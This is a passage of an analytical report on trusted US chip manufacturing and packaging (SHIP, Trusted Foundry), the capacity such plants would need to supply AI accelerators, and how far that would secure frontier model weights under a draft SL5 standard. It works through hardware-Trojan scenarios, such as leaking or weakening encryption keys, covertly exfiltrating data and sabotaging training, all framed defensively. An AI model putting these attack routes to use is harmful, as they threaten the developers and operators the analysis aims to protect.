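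That is a plan to adopt the part, and there is no public record of an MH-60R in service with it. BAE has said less, and although NSTXL (2023) said at the 2023 handover that BAE would be the first defence company to put the devices into an established weapons program, it did not name the program. The public evidence therefore supports one named platform in development and no confirmed deployment. There could be other platforms or deployments that are not public, since electronic-warfare equipment is often classified.

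DoD started a follow-on program called STEAM PIPE, which funds new chiplets and efforts to bring the existing packages into use. NSTXL's *Strategic Transition of Microelectronics to Accelerate Modernization* lists seven awards on 22 March 2024, to BAE, Lockheed Martin, Marvell, Northrop Grumman, Xilinx and two parts of Raytheon. BAE received $22 million. According to I-Connect007, BAE's chiplets will be available to the whole US defence industry.

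A slide from Shenoy (2023) gives SHIP's long-term aim as a "self-sustaining model" for buying advanced chips in small, varied orders. SHIP hasn't yet shown that it can sustain itself. The government paid for the packages, then for a program to place them in weapons, and then for more chiplets. If contractors begin to reorder packages from their own program budgets, that will be much better evidence that the model works.

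### The packaging sites in 2026

Intel's packaging business now has large prospective commercial customers. In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, according to Shilov. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reports that Intel said on 4 December it had started the first batches of an AI package about 120 millimetres on each side. The package has ten times the area of MCP-1 and uses more than 20 bridges, with a newer version of EMIB that also carries power up through the bridge.

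Intel did not name the customer or say what share of the packages work. A base that wide can bend as it heats and cools, which moves the tiny contacts out of line. Production is due to increase in 2027. This is roughly what DoD wanted from SHIP, since commercial orders keep the technology current and pay for most of it. But a contractor who wants 500 radar packages may have to compete for engineers and machine time with a customer who wants hundreds of thousands.

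Altera, which sells MCP-1's product family, has also continued it with a model made in the United States on the Intel 7 process, and engineering samples date from 2026, according to Microwave Journal's *Altera Introduces Next Generation Agilex 9 Direct RF-Series SoC FPGA*.

Qorvo's Richardson site has a new owner, Skyworks, another American maker of radio chips, which completed its combination with Qorvo by 6 October 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Skyworks completes combination with Qorvo*. Qorvo's *Advanced Packaging*, a sales page with a 2026 copyright date, still offers packaging and testing at Richardson. A change of owner can require a plant to be accredited again, so a program office should check Richardson's current status before it orders. The deal is less worrying than IBM's sale to GlobalFoundries because the new owner is American. But Skyworks expects the merger to save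 at least $500 million a year, and small defence lines can be easy to cut.

### What a trusted packager can vouch for

A trusted packager helps most with custody of the dies. If 540 dies arrive and 520 leave in packages, the records must show what happened to the other 20, and an inspector can ask to see the remains of any that broke. Poonjolai and colleagues say Intel's production data on materials, measurements and process control would give DoD a better view of the supply chain. The project team also reviewed where someone could steal or alter designs, processes or physical parts, and looked for gaps in Intel's existing precautions. The team published no estimate of how often those precautions would catch an attacker.

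Custody records begin when a die arrives, so they can't show whether the right die was sent. A cryptographic identity check can help. The packager sends the die a random number, and the die uses a secret key to compute a response that a substitute without the key can't produce. But somebody has to load the key earlier, probably during wafer testing, and that person could also load it into a substitute. An analogue die may have nowhere to store a key. Even a perfect identity check won't expose a Trojan built into the expected die, because the altered die still has the correct key.

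Dies can keep authenticating each other after the package is sealed. AIB only specifies how bits cross the bridge, so authentication requires additional circuits in the dies. For example, the sender could attach a 128-bit cryptographic tag to each block of data, and the receiver could reject any block whose tag is wrong. With blocks of 4,096 bits, the tags would add about 3 percent to the traffic. But at 960 gigabits per second, each block takes 4.3 nanoseconds to arrive, so waiting for the whole block would more than double AIB's delay. Blocks of 512 bits would arrive in about half a nanosecond, but the tags would add 25 percent to the traffic.

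Tags would stop an extra die from changing the data unnoticed, and encryption would stop it from reading the data. Neither helps if the sender is compromised, because a converter with a Trojan could erase an aircraft from the radar signal and then attach a valid tag to the false data.

### A small trusted die among untrusted ones

If DoD can't get every die from a trusted foundry, it could make one small die in an accredited plant and combine it with more powerful commercial ones. SHIP was designed partly for this. Poonjolai and colleagues say its benefits to DoD include being able to use dies from several foundries and add secret functions after the foundry stage. How much protection the small die provides depends on its function.

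Secure packaging can keep part of a design secret, such as a radar's method for generating its pulses, if that part fits on a 12 nm die. But the trusted die has to do the secret calculation itself, because a Trojan in a commercial processor can read any data or instructions that processor receives.

The trusted part could also act as a guard, like the memory-checking circuits that Williams and colleagues proposed for the interposer. SHIP's bridges can't do this because they have no transistors. A designer would have to add a guard die and send traffic across two bridges instead of one, which would double the delay and energy per bit.

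The guard also has to sit on every path that needs protection. In MCP-1, the programmable chip connects to both the converter and the transceiver. If the programmable chip contained a Trojan, it could send copies of radar data directly out through the transceiver, while only normal traffic passed through a guard between the programmable chip and the converter. A guard on the transceiver's side would be more likely to catch the leak, but it would need a way to distinguish legitimate output from leaked data.

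A guard that checks addresses will miss wrong arithmetic. For some calculations, a small die can check the answers directly. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is a large part of the work in both digital radar and neural networks, and the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheap test for it in 1977. Suppose an untrusted die reports that A × B = C. The trusted die picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and checks whether

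A(Br) = Cr

A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, so 20 independent tests would miss it less than once in a million attempts. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations. The 20 tests together take about 8 billion, less than 1 percent as many.

Moving the data is much harder. The three matrices hold about 200 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they would take 3.4 milliseconds to cross a link running at 960 gigabits per second, while a processor that does 10¹⁵ operations per second could finish the multiplication in 1.1 milliseconds. The trusted die would also have to get A and B from somewhere other than the processor it is checking. Because fast processors round their results, the test has to allow small differences, which an attacker could exploit.

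To keep the traffic manageable, the trusted die could check one multiplication in 100, chosen at random after the processor has committed to its answers. This would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a Trojan that spoiled 300 results by more than the rounding allowance, but only a 1 percent chance of catching one that spoiled a single result.

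## Whether trusted production lines could make enough AI accelerators

DoD's trusted suppliers mostly handle orders of a few hundred or a few thousand chips. A single AI data centre can hold several hundred thousand accelerators, so even a perfectly secure production line would be of limited use to a frontier developer unless it could produce at that scale.

### What AI developers buy

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses mainly revenue and prices to estimate how many accelerators each company ships. Its estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 2.7 million accelerators.

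| Designer | Accelerators shipped, July to September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 |
| Google | 781,000 |
| Amazon | 575,000 |
| Huawei | 200,000 |
| AMD | 114,000 |

Amazon's figure is the least certain. In its separate estimates of chip components, Epoch AI puts Amazon's volume that quarter at 290,000, which would lower the total to 2.4 million. DIGITIMES put the total for all of 2025 at more than 10 million, which is consistent with Epoch's 7.7 million for the first three quarters.

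Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Newer chips are also faster, so the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, held about 440,000 Nvidia GPUs by June 2026, in clusters of 110,000, 110,000 and 220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That one site held more than four times the 100,000 units that the National Academies committee thought too few for modern chip development.

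The GPUs in Colossus 2 cost about $18 billion at Epoch's average prices of $37,000 for an Nvidia B200 and $43,000 for the newer B300. GlobalFoundries' ten-year Trusted Foundry contract is worth at most $3.1 billion. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for one quarter in late 2026, or more than $3.1 billion every three days.

### Wafers for a million accelerators

Suppose each accelerator needs two compute dies of 800 square millimetres, roughly the arrangement in Nvidia's Rubin. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer divides the wafer's area by the die's area and then subtracts the partial dies around the edge:

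dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and A is the die's area. The result is about 88 − 24 = 64 candidate dies per wafer.

Dust and processing faults ruin some of them. If defects land at random with an average density D, the share of dies with no defects at all is

Y = e^(−DA)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 8 square centimetres has 0.8 defects on average, so about 45 percent of dies (e^(−0.8)) have none. The wafer therefore gives about 29 flawless dies, enough for 14 accelerators. A million accelerators need about 70,000 wafers.

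Chipmakers can sell some dies that have defects, because much of an accelerator consists of repeated blocks and the maker can switch off a broken one. Nvidia put 84 processor blocks on the die of its V100 in 2017 and sold the chip with 80 of them working. If the maker can switch off blocks in three quarters of the die and always has enough spares, a defect ruins the die only when it lands in the other 2 square centimetres, and the yield rises to e^(−0.2), or 82 percent.

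| Defects per cm² | Flawless dies per wafer | Wafers per million accelerators, flawless dies only | Wafers per million accelerators, with salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43 | 47,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 70,000 | 38,000 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 155,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 767,000 | 70,000 |

Salvage helps most on an immature process. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, it cuts the number of wafers needed by a factor of 11. The assumption of unlimited spares is optimistic at that defect density, because the average die would have 2.4 defects in its repeated blocks. Epoch's component model uses yields of 50 to 85 percent for advanced dies, which fits a mature process with some salvage. The model also accounts for failed packages, since the good dies in them are usually lost. If 95 percent of packages work, the number of wafers needed rises from 70,000 to 73,000.

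TSMC could absorb such an order without much trouble. Epoch estimates that TSMC shipped about 1.28 million wafers of its 3 nm generation in 2025, and 70,000 is about 5 percent of that. At $20,000 each, the 70,000 wafers would cost $1.4 billion, or $1,400 per accelerator. A trusted line that charged twice as much per wafer would add only about 3 percent to the price of a $43,000 GPU. Price is therefore unlikely to keep AI developers away from a trusted line, and capacity is a much bigger obstacle.

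### What a 70 percent yield on Intel 18A means

Intel 18A is the obvious candidate for trusted production at the leading edge. Its yield had reportedly reached 70 percent by November 2026, but that figure is hard to interpret without the die size.

If 70 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies worked, a million accelerators would need 45,000 wafers. But Intel's main 18A product has been a laptop processor, which has much smaller dies. If the 70 percent refers to a die of 100 square millimetres, the yield formula implies 0.36 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 6 percent of the large dies would have no defects, and a million accelerators would need about 540,000 wafers, or 64,000 if many of the defective dies could still be used.

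A designer could also use smaller dies. Four dies of 400 square millimetres have the same total area as two of 800, but each defect ruins less silicon. At 0.36 defects per square centimetre, this change alone would reduce the requirement from 540,000 wafers to about 117,000. The package would have more dies to join and more connections that could fail.

Intel hasn't disclosed how many wafers a month its protected route can handle, so this estimate assumes a plant that processes 20,000 a month, or 240,000 a year. It also assumes that Intel reserves a fifth of them for AI customers because it needs most of the rest for its own processors. Those 48,000 wafers would make about 690,000 accelerators a year at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At 0.36, they would make fewer than 90,000 without salvage and about 750,000 with it. So an American plant of a plausible size could fill a data centre like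 Colossus 2 within a year, but only if the process produces few defects or the chip design allows defective chips to be salvaged.

Guarding that many wafers looks feasible, though expensive. A sealed pod usually holds 25 wafers, so 70,000 wafers a year means starting about eight pods a day. Each pod would be subject to an accredited supplier's custody rules, including logs and line-of-sight monitoring. Pods stay in the plant for months and pass through many machines, so a few hundred would be in progress at any time. Packaging is harder to monitor because the wafers yield more than 5,000 working dies a day, which are then packaged with about 22,000 memory stacks.

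### Going back to 12 nm

GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, already has the top DoD accreditation, which covers its 12 nm process. GlobalFoundries' *GF Malta, New York* gives the site's capacity as 400,000 wafers a year. That figure covers everything the site makes, including radio chips and silicon photonics, so its capacity for trusted 12 nm chips must be smaller.

Nvidia's V100 shows roughly what a plant like this could make. TSMC built it on a 12 nm process in 2017, with a die of about 815 square millimetres. Nvidia rated it at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 300 watts. The B200, one of the chips in Colossus 2, performs 2,250 trillion, 18 times as many, according to *AI Chip Wars* (2026), an unsigned data page. Epoch lists the B200 at 1,200 watts.

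| | V100, 12 nm | B200 | V100s needed to match one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 18 |
| Power | 300 watts | 1,200 watts | 5,400 watts |

Matching the 440,000 GPUs in Colossus 2 would take about 7.9 million V100s. (The calculation treats the B200 and B300 as the same chip because Epoch rates them as equally fast in 8-bit arithmetic.) At 29 flawless dies per wafer, making that many V100s would take about 275,000 wafers, or more than two thirds of the Malta site's annual capacity. Using partly defective dies as well would reduce the number to about 150,000 wafers.

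The electricity is harder to find. The V100s would use 4.5 times as much power for the same work. Colossus 2 draws up to 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, so a 12 nm equivalent would need about 4,300. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest existing site at about 1,037 megawatts and the city of San Diego's average demand at about 800. The extra electricity would be roughly 29 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $1.7 billion a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. A company that had spent $36 billion on the site might accept that. Getting a grid connection or enough turbines for four gigawatts would probably be a bigger problem than the cost of the electricity.

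Using 18 of the older V100s in place of one B200 would also worsen other shortages. At four memory stacks each, the V100s would need 72 stacks instead of 8, along with 18 packages instead of one and a much larger network to connect them. A frontier developer would also lose some of the chips' theoretical speed while they waited for data from each other.

A new 12 nm design could improve on the V100 by using the 8-bit arithmetic that many developers now prefer and leaving out circuits that AI doesn't need. Even if these changes halved the number of chips and the power, the site would still draw more than two gigawatts. The comparison also understates the older node's disadvantage, because Rubin, which Nvidia began selling in 2026, is faster than the B200. An accredited 12 nm line could reasonably supply a small, slow cluster for work that needs unusual protection, but not a replacement for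 a frontier data centre.

### Memory and packaging

A trusted foundry that made every logic die would still depend on other suppliers for most of an accelerator's components, measured by cost. By the end of 2025, memory made up 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components and logic dies made up 13 or 14 percent, according to Epoch AI.

Packaging takes a lot of silicon. TSMC makes the connecting layer for its CoWoS packages on 300-millimetre wafers. Two 800-square-millimetre dies and eight 121-square-millimetre memory stacks cover about 2,570 square millimetres. With some room around them, about 13 packages fit on a wafer. If 95 percent of the packages work, a million accelerators need 81,000 wafers for packaging, which is more than they need for logic.

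The table puts a million accelerators beside the supply of 2025, using Epoch's prices and a memory price of $15 per gigabyte.

| Input | Needed for a million accelerators | Cost | Compared with supply in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 70,000 | $1.4 billion | 5% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers |
| Packaging wafers | 81,000 | $1.4 billion | 13% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | 8 million stacks of 36 gigabytes | $4.3 billion | 12% of the world market |

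The main shortage shifted from packaging to memory during 2025. The four largest US designers used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at the start of the year, but about 84 percent by the end as TSMC expanded. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory rose, reaching 97 percent in the last quarter. Over the whole year, they used only 10 to 12 percent of advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI's two estimates.

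Since then logic has become scarce too, because accelerators have moved to TSMC's 3 nm generation. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis figures in which AI accounts for just under 60 percent of that generation's output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. The earlier figures were so low partly because they included 5 nm wafers and the phone chips on them. A new American source of logic wafers is therefore more useful to AI developers than it would have been two years ago, but the extra dies will sit in storage if memory is still short.

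High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and no DoD program covers close to that much capacity. A trusted accelerator would require at least one memory maker to accept the same plant inspections as the foundry.

The substrate is a smaller but awkward problem. This layered board underneath the package spreads the fine connections out to a size that a circuit board can use. Suppliers in Japan and Taiwan make most advanced substrates. A substrate has no transistors, but it carries power and every external signal, so someone could hide a small component or a tap in it.

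### Moving a design to another foundry

TSMC has essentially the whole market for logic chips in AI data centres, according to Design & Reuse. Its customers include Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anyone who wants accelerators from Intel or GlobalFoundries must therefore persuade one of these designers to move a chip to those foundries, or start a new design.

A designer moving a chip to another foundry can keep the description of what the chip does, but has to redo the physical layout. The circuit blocks that connect the chip to its memory and to other chips are tuned to one foundry's transistors, so the designer needs new versions and has to prove them on test chips. Intel 18A's rear power wiring requires a further change because it affects how heat leaves the chip.

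Adapting an accelerator to a second foundry after launch takes too long, because new models quickly replace old ones. Nvidia first shipped the B300 in mid-2025, and it was outselling the B200 by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. A version of the B200 made at Intel and released two years late would have competed with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. To avoid that delay, a designer has to develop for both foundries at once, with two teams and two sets of masks. Development alone can cost up to $1 billion, so the second version needs large sales of its own. A $1 billion development cost adds $20,000 to each accelerator if the designer sells 50,000 and $1,000 if it sells a million.

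Chip designers have moved cautiously toward Intel. Nvidia tested 18A with RAMP-C funding. Microsoft, which designs its own accelerators, said in February 2024 that it would have a chip made on 18A but didn't specify what kind, and it has since committed to using Intel's packaging. Fortinet became the first named outside customer for the older Intel 4 process in July 2026, according to James's *Intel to co-develop and manufacture Fortinet's next-gen firewall ASIC on Intel 4* (2026), but its chip is for firewalls. No AI chip designer is publicly known to have placed a volume order with Intel for an accelerator's compute dies.

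Packaging commitments may matter more than they seem, because Intel can package dies made by TSMC. A designer can therefore have Intel do the packaging without redoing the layout of its compute dies. This would give a company that already works with DoD one of the production steps where capacity is scarcest. The dies would still come from TSMC, which is outside the trusted supply chain.

### How much happens in the United States

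Epoch estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Almost all production has been in other countries. The United States had no commercial-scale manufacturing of leading-edge logic chips in 2022, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), and the Commerce Department expects the US share of that manufacturing to reach 20 percent by 2030.

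US production has advanced furthest for compute dies. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell dies (the family that includes the B200) made at TSMC's plant in Arizona. This showed that a leading accelerator's dies could be made in the US without DoD accreditation or a Secure Enclave. But TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines were in Taiwan, so the Arizona dies had to be shipped there to be made into accelerators.

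Amkor, a large packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona to fill part of that gap. The Commerce Department had awarded it $407 million by July 2025, and when Amkor broke ground that October, it expected to begin production in early 2028. Intel is further ahead, with packaging in production and the first batches of its large AI package under way.

Memory production lags behind, with the United States making only 3 percent of the two most common types of memory chip in 2022. The Commerce Department has since awarded Micron $6.4 billion for five projects and SK Hynix nearly $1 billion in grants and loans for one. The SK Hynix project is a plant in Indiana that would stack and package high-bandwidth memory, using memory wafers from South Korea. In 2024, the company planned to open the plant in the second half of 2028. Commerce also awarded $75 million to Absolics, which is developing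 glass-core substrates in Georgia.

As of late 2026, an American supply chain could plausibly provide compute dies from TSMC or Intel and packaging from Intel, but the memory and most of the substrates would have to come from abroad until at least 2028. A plant's location also does not prove that its chips are free of Trojans. TSMC's Arizona plant reduces the risk of a war or blockade cutting off supply, but it still depends on the same company's engineers, software and mask data as the plants in Taiwan.

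### How long it takes to build more

GAO found that a new chip plant costs at least several billion dollars and takes two to five years to become operational. GlobalFoundries expects to operate two new plants in New York as part of an investment of up to $21 billion, but they will make what it calls foundational chips, not leading-edge ones.

Federal grants speed up the expansion of chip production only modestly. They covered a median of 14 percent of the expected capital cost of the projects that Commerce supported. The milestones for those projects run to October 2033, and some have already slipped. One company delayed two projects by two years so that it could open another site sooner, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

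The government has also given up some of its influence over Intel's schedule. When it took its stake in August 2025, the Commerce Department removed the outstanding milestones and expected completion dates from Intel's awards. Intel's six projects now count as complete once it has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, whether or not a plant reaches a given output. This helped Intel when it needed cash, but Intel is DoD's only leading-edge partner, and it now has no deadline under those awards for the capacity that a trusted AI supply would need.

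Packaging research has also lost funding. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion out of the $11 billion Congress had provided for chip research. It cancelled or paused the awards in its advanced packaging program, and by August 2026 it had no detailed plan for replacing them. The cuts make new American suppliers less likely to appear in the early 2030s, though they don't affect the plants that companies are already building.

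Meanwhile, the market keeps growing. TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers in 2026 to be 11 times what it was in 2022, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. If demand grew 2.5-fold a year, a plant that could supply 10 percent of the market when its builders broke ground would supply about 1.6 percent when it opened two years later. (The 2.5-fold figure is for computing power, and wafer demand grows more slowly, so the true drop would be smaller.)

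### Whether AI demand could change the bargain

DoD has always bought too few chips to have much influence over manufacturers. AI developers buy far more, so they might be able to get what DoD couldn't. The order for Colossus 2's GPUs alone would have been large enough to pay for a whole production line, and a developer could ask for cleared staff, separate handling and regular inspection as a condition of buying.

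I think the economic half of this argument is right. Security costs that would ruin a radar program become small when spread over a million accelerators. If a protected route cost an extra $1 billion a year, it would add $1,000 to each chip at a volume of a million a year. Intel also needs outside customers more than TSMC does, and it has already built a protected route at the government's expense, so an AI company would be asking for a larger version of that route.

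But most AI developers aren't the foundry's customers. They buy from Nvidia, which chooses who makes its dies, memory and packages. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had climbed to $540 billion by November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). With obligations that large, it has little room to move a product line just to give one buyer better custody records. Google and Amazon are in a stronger position because they design their own accelerators and use very large numbers of them.

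The shortage also gives sellers more bargaining power. While TSMC and the memory makers can sell everything they produce, they don't need to accept a customer who wants outsiders in the plant and slower handling. A developer that insisted on these terms might receive its chips later than its rivals. AI developers can offer more money than DoD ever could, but for now the demand for AI chips gives foundries an even stronger reason to refuse. Intel is the exception, as long as it has unused capacity.

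A developer could instead use trusted accelerators only for its most sensitive models and ordinary ones for everything else. A protected cluster of 50,000 accelerators would need 400,000 memory stacks and, at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 3,500 logic wafers, or roughly 290 a month if production took a year. An overlay in an existing plant could probably handle that many wafers. But 50,000 accelerators are too few to recover the cost of designing a chip just for them, so the cluster would have to use one that a designer already makes in much larger numbers at the same plant for ordinary customers. For now, no leading accelerator comes from a plant with a known protected route.

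## Whether the assurance would be enough to protect frontier AI models

If a developer got 50,000 accelerators through a protected route in an American plant, meeting SL5 would still mean withstanding an attack by the equivalent of about 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. That budget would pay for about three years of DoD's Trusted Foundry contract, and the attacker could spend all of it on one target.

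Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft standard mainly for an AI lab that is close to automating its own research. Such a lab faces sabotage as well as theft. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argues that if the United States and China were closely matched in AI, each would have strong reasons to sabotage the other's models, and the victim might never catch up. The draft therefore covers a model's confidentiality, integrity and availability, much the same goals that DMEA sets for a radar chip.

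### What the draft requires of accelerators and suppliers

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a group of AI labs, data-centre operators, chip providers and security specialists, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It assumes that an attacker may control the host, the ordinary computer that feeds work to the accelerators. An accelerator therefore has to protect the model without the host's help, which takes six features:

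- **Root of trust:** a protected circuit holds an identity key from the factory and checks the firmware when the chip starts.
- **Memory isolation:** the accelerator decides which memory the host can read, and the host can't override it.
- **Encrypted links:** data travels between accelerators in encrypted form, so tapping a cable reveals nothing useful.
- **Code checks:** the chip runs only signed firmware and signed programs.
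- **Attestation:** accelerators prove their identity and firmware to each other before they exchange data.
- **Tamper protection:** the chip detects physical attacks on its compute cores and memory, and may erase its secrets in response.

Commercial accelerators fell short of this list when the draft appeared. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks, and vendors generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Even with signed code, an attacker who controls the host could run approved operations in an order that leaks data. Firmware could enforce the right order, but only the vendor can add that feature. Without the vendor's help, a developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data, though this takes more engineering.

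Most of these features have to be in the design before tape-out. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Hardware security features take years to develop, so an AI developer that wants them by then has to negotiate with Nvidia or another chip designer now. Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question.

The requirements for suppliers are less specific and mostly refer to existing NIST guidance. A developer should keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously, screen outside engineers with access to critical parts, and pass its security terms down to subcontractors. It should also buy from several sources where it can, which is hard for accelerators because TSMC makes the logic dies for nearly all of them.

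Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of the accelerators. It checks that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests can reveal a missing or broken security feature, but a dormant Trojan would pass them. The draft also calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, but it sets no sample size or detection rate, and such inspections can easily miss small changes in a leading-edge chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass all its other protections.

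### What a trusted factory would add

A trusted factory would make that kind of attack harder, but it would meet only part of the draft's requirements.

| Requirement | What a trusted factory can do | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Identity keys | Load them in a guarded area and record who had access | A design that makes keys predictable |
| Memory isolation and encrypted links | Reproduce the circuits unchanged | Circuits that are missing or faulty in the design |
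| Signed firmware | Put the right verification key in each chip | Flaws in the firmware, or theft of the vendor's signing key |
| Tamper protection | Guard the chip during manufacture | Physical attacks after delivery |
| Vetted suppliers | Use cleared staff in the plant | Design software and licensed blocks from uncleared companies |

A Category 1A plant could make a perfect copy of a Blackwell chip, but the copy would still rely on the host for memory isolation.

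Firmware is probably the largest gap, because the vendor keeps changing it after the chip leaves the factory. Under the draft, an accelerator must reject any firmware that its vendor hasn't signed, which makes the signing key a very valuable target. In ordinary computing, several groups of attackers have used code-signing keys stolen from Microsoft in hundreds of malicious programs (RAND, 2024). An attacker with an accelerator vendor's key could write firmware that every chip of a given model would accept, wherever the chip was made.

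A trusted factory still matters for chips made at the newest process nodes, where inspection is weakest. But it does little to protect against dishonest designers, whom the NIST white paper on collusion ranked as the greater threat.

### One altered accelerator behind an air gap

Suppose one accelerator with a Trojan goes undetected and is installed in a data centre that follows the draft. The accelerator would be in a Weight Enclave, the isolated inner network that holds the model's weights, where only approved software runs and hardware restricts outgoing data. A large model is usually spread over many accelerators, so the altered chip would have access to its own share of the weights and whatever data neighbouring accelerators send it.

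Stealing the whole model would be very slow. Weights take up terabytes, which makes them impossible to memorise and hard to smuggle out, according to IAPS's think-tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. RAND's benchmark for SL5 lets no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network by any route. Even if a thief could use that entire allowance, a 2-terabyte model would take 40 months to extract. If the Trojan could hide its data in only 1 percent of the permitted traffic, the theft would take more than 300 years.

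The same limit does almost nothing to protect small secrets. Fifty gigabytes a month averages about 150,000 bits per second, so a 256-bit encryption key could be leaked in a fifth of a second using only 1 percent of the traffic. A thief would also need the data that the key decrypts. The draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives, and someone who had both the key and a stolen drive could read everything on it.

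Research ideas also take little data to convey. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. If the limit on outgoing data were tight enough to stop such leaks, it would also stop the lab from getting useful results out.

A Trojan that weakens keys doesn't have to send anything. If it made a 256-bit key depend on only 32 random bits, there would be about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a computer trying a billion per second would find the right one in under five seconds. The key would look normal to its owner. RAND describes a similar weakness in an export version of TETRA, a radio encryption standard that police forces use. The weakness limited keys to 32 bits from 1995, and the public learned of it only in 2023.

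The altered chip could also help an insider. If it no longer blocked access to its memory, a technician who controls the host but has no permission to read the weights might be able to read them anyway. The developer would then depend on its other precautions, such as a rule that nobody works in the secure area alone. Air gaps also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified isolated networks detected about 300 unintended communications a year.

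Sabotage is the hardest of these harms to prevent, because it needs neither outgoing data nor an insider. Large training runs synchronize thousands of accelerators, so one that stops can delay all the others. If altered chips forced one half-hour restart a day, the developer would lose about 2 percent of its computing time, and its engineers might blame ordinary hardware faults. A chip that kept running but gave slightly wrong results could do more damage, because the developer might train a worse model without knowing why.

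The attacker can't send a command across the air gap, but training data and prompts come in from outside and could carry a trigger. The draft requires a developer to screen all this data, though it says the best current methods are inadequate against a sophisticated attacker.

The developer could run some calculations on two chips and compare the answers. This would expose a single altered chip if it gave a wrong answer during a comparison. But if the attacker had changed the mask used to make both chips, both could give the same wrong answer. Comparing an Nvidia chip with a Google one would help against a Trojan in either company's design, but TSMC would probably have made both, so an attacker there could have altered both.

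### Who can order from a trusted plant

Thiergart and colleagues mention the Trusted Foundry program once. They note that private companies can use it only when contracting for the government, and that it could be useful for some components if the government cooperates.

The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) limits its resources to government use and requires a valid government sponsor. Under an older TAPO notice, contractors with a sponsor could also use the foundry for their own research. A newer Defense Microelectronics Activity program called Rapid Assured Access, worth up to $500 million, would add contracts with more American foundries, but according to GovConWire, its intended users are the Department of Defense and defence contractors.

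An AI developer therefore needs a government project as well as money. Without one, it can use only an accredited plant's commercial route.

A dispute between DoD and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how fragile sponsorship can be. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while DoD wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. DoD then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August, a judge in San Francisco had ruled that a separate designation, made under a different law, was unlawful. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s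 Case Next?* that the full appeals court will probably rehear the case.

The restrictions cover the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. They don't stop Anthropic from buying chips, but a DoD office would presumably hesitate to sponsor a company that DoD calls a risk. Another department might sponsor it instead, since TAPO's older notice let other agencies use the foundry if they supplied the funding. Any developer that relied on trusted chips would similarly risk losing its supply over a disagreement unrelated to hardware.

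### Small guard chips around ordinary accelerators

If trusted plants can't supply the accelerators, they might still make the much smaller chips that control what data enters and leaves the accelerators. RAND recommends that every connection between the protected equipment and the outside world go through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. This hardware would accept only requests to run the model, and perhaps to train it. The SL5 draft adds hardware limits on outgoing data and requires two encryptors, from different companies, on every link between sites. The draft also suggests that the Trusted Foundry program could supply "some components", and these devices would be natural candidates.

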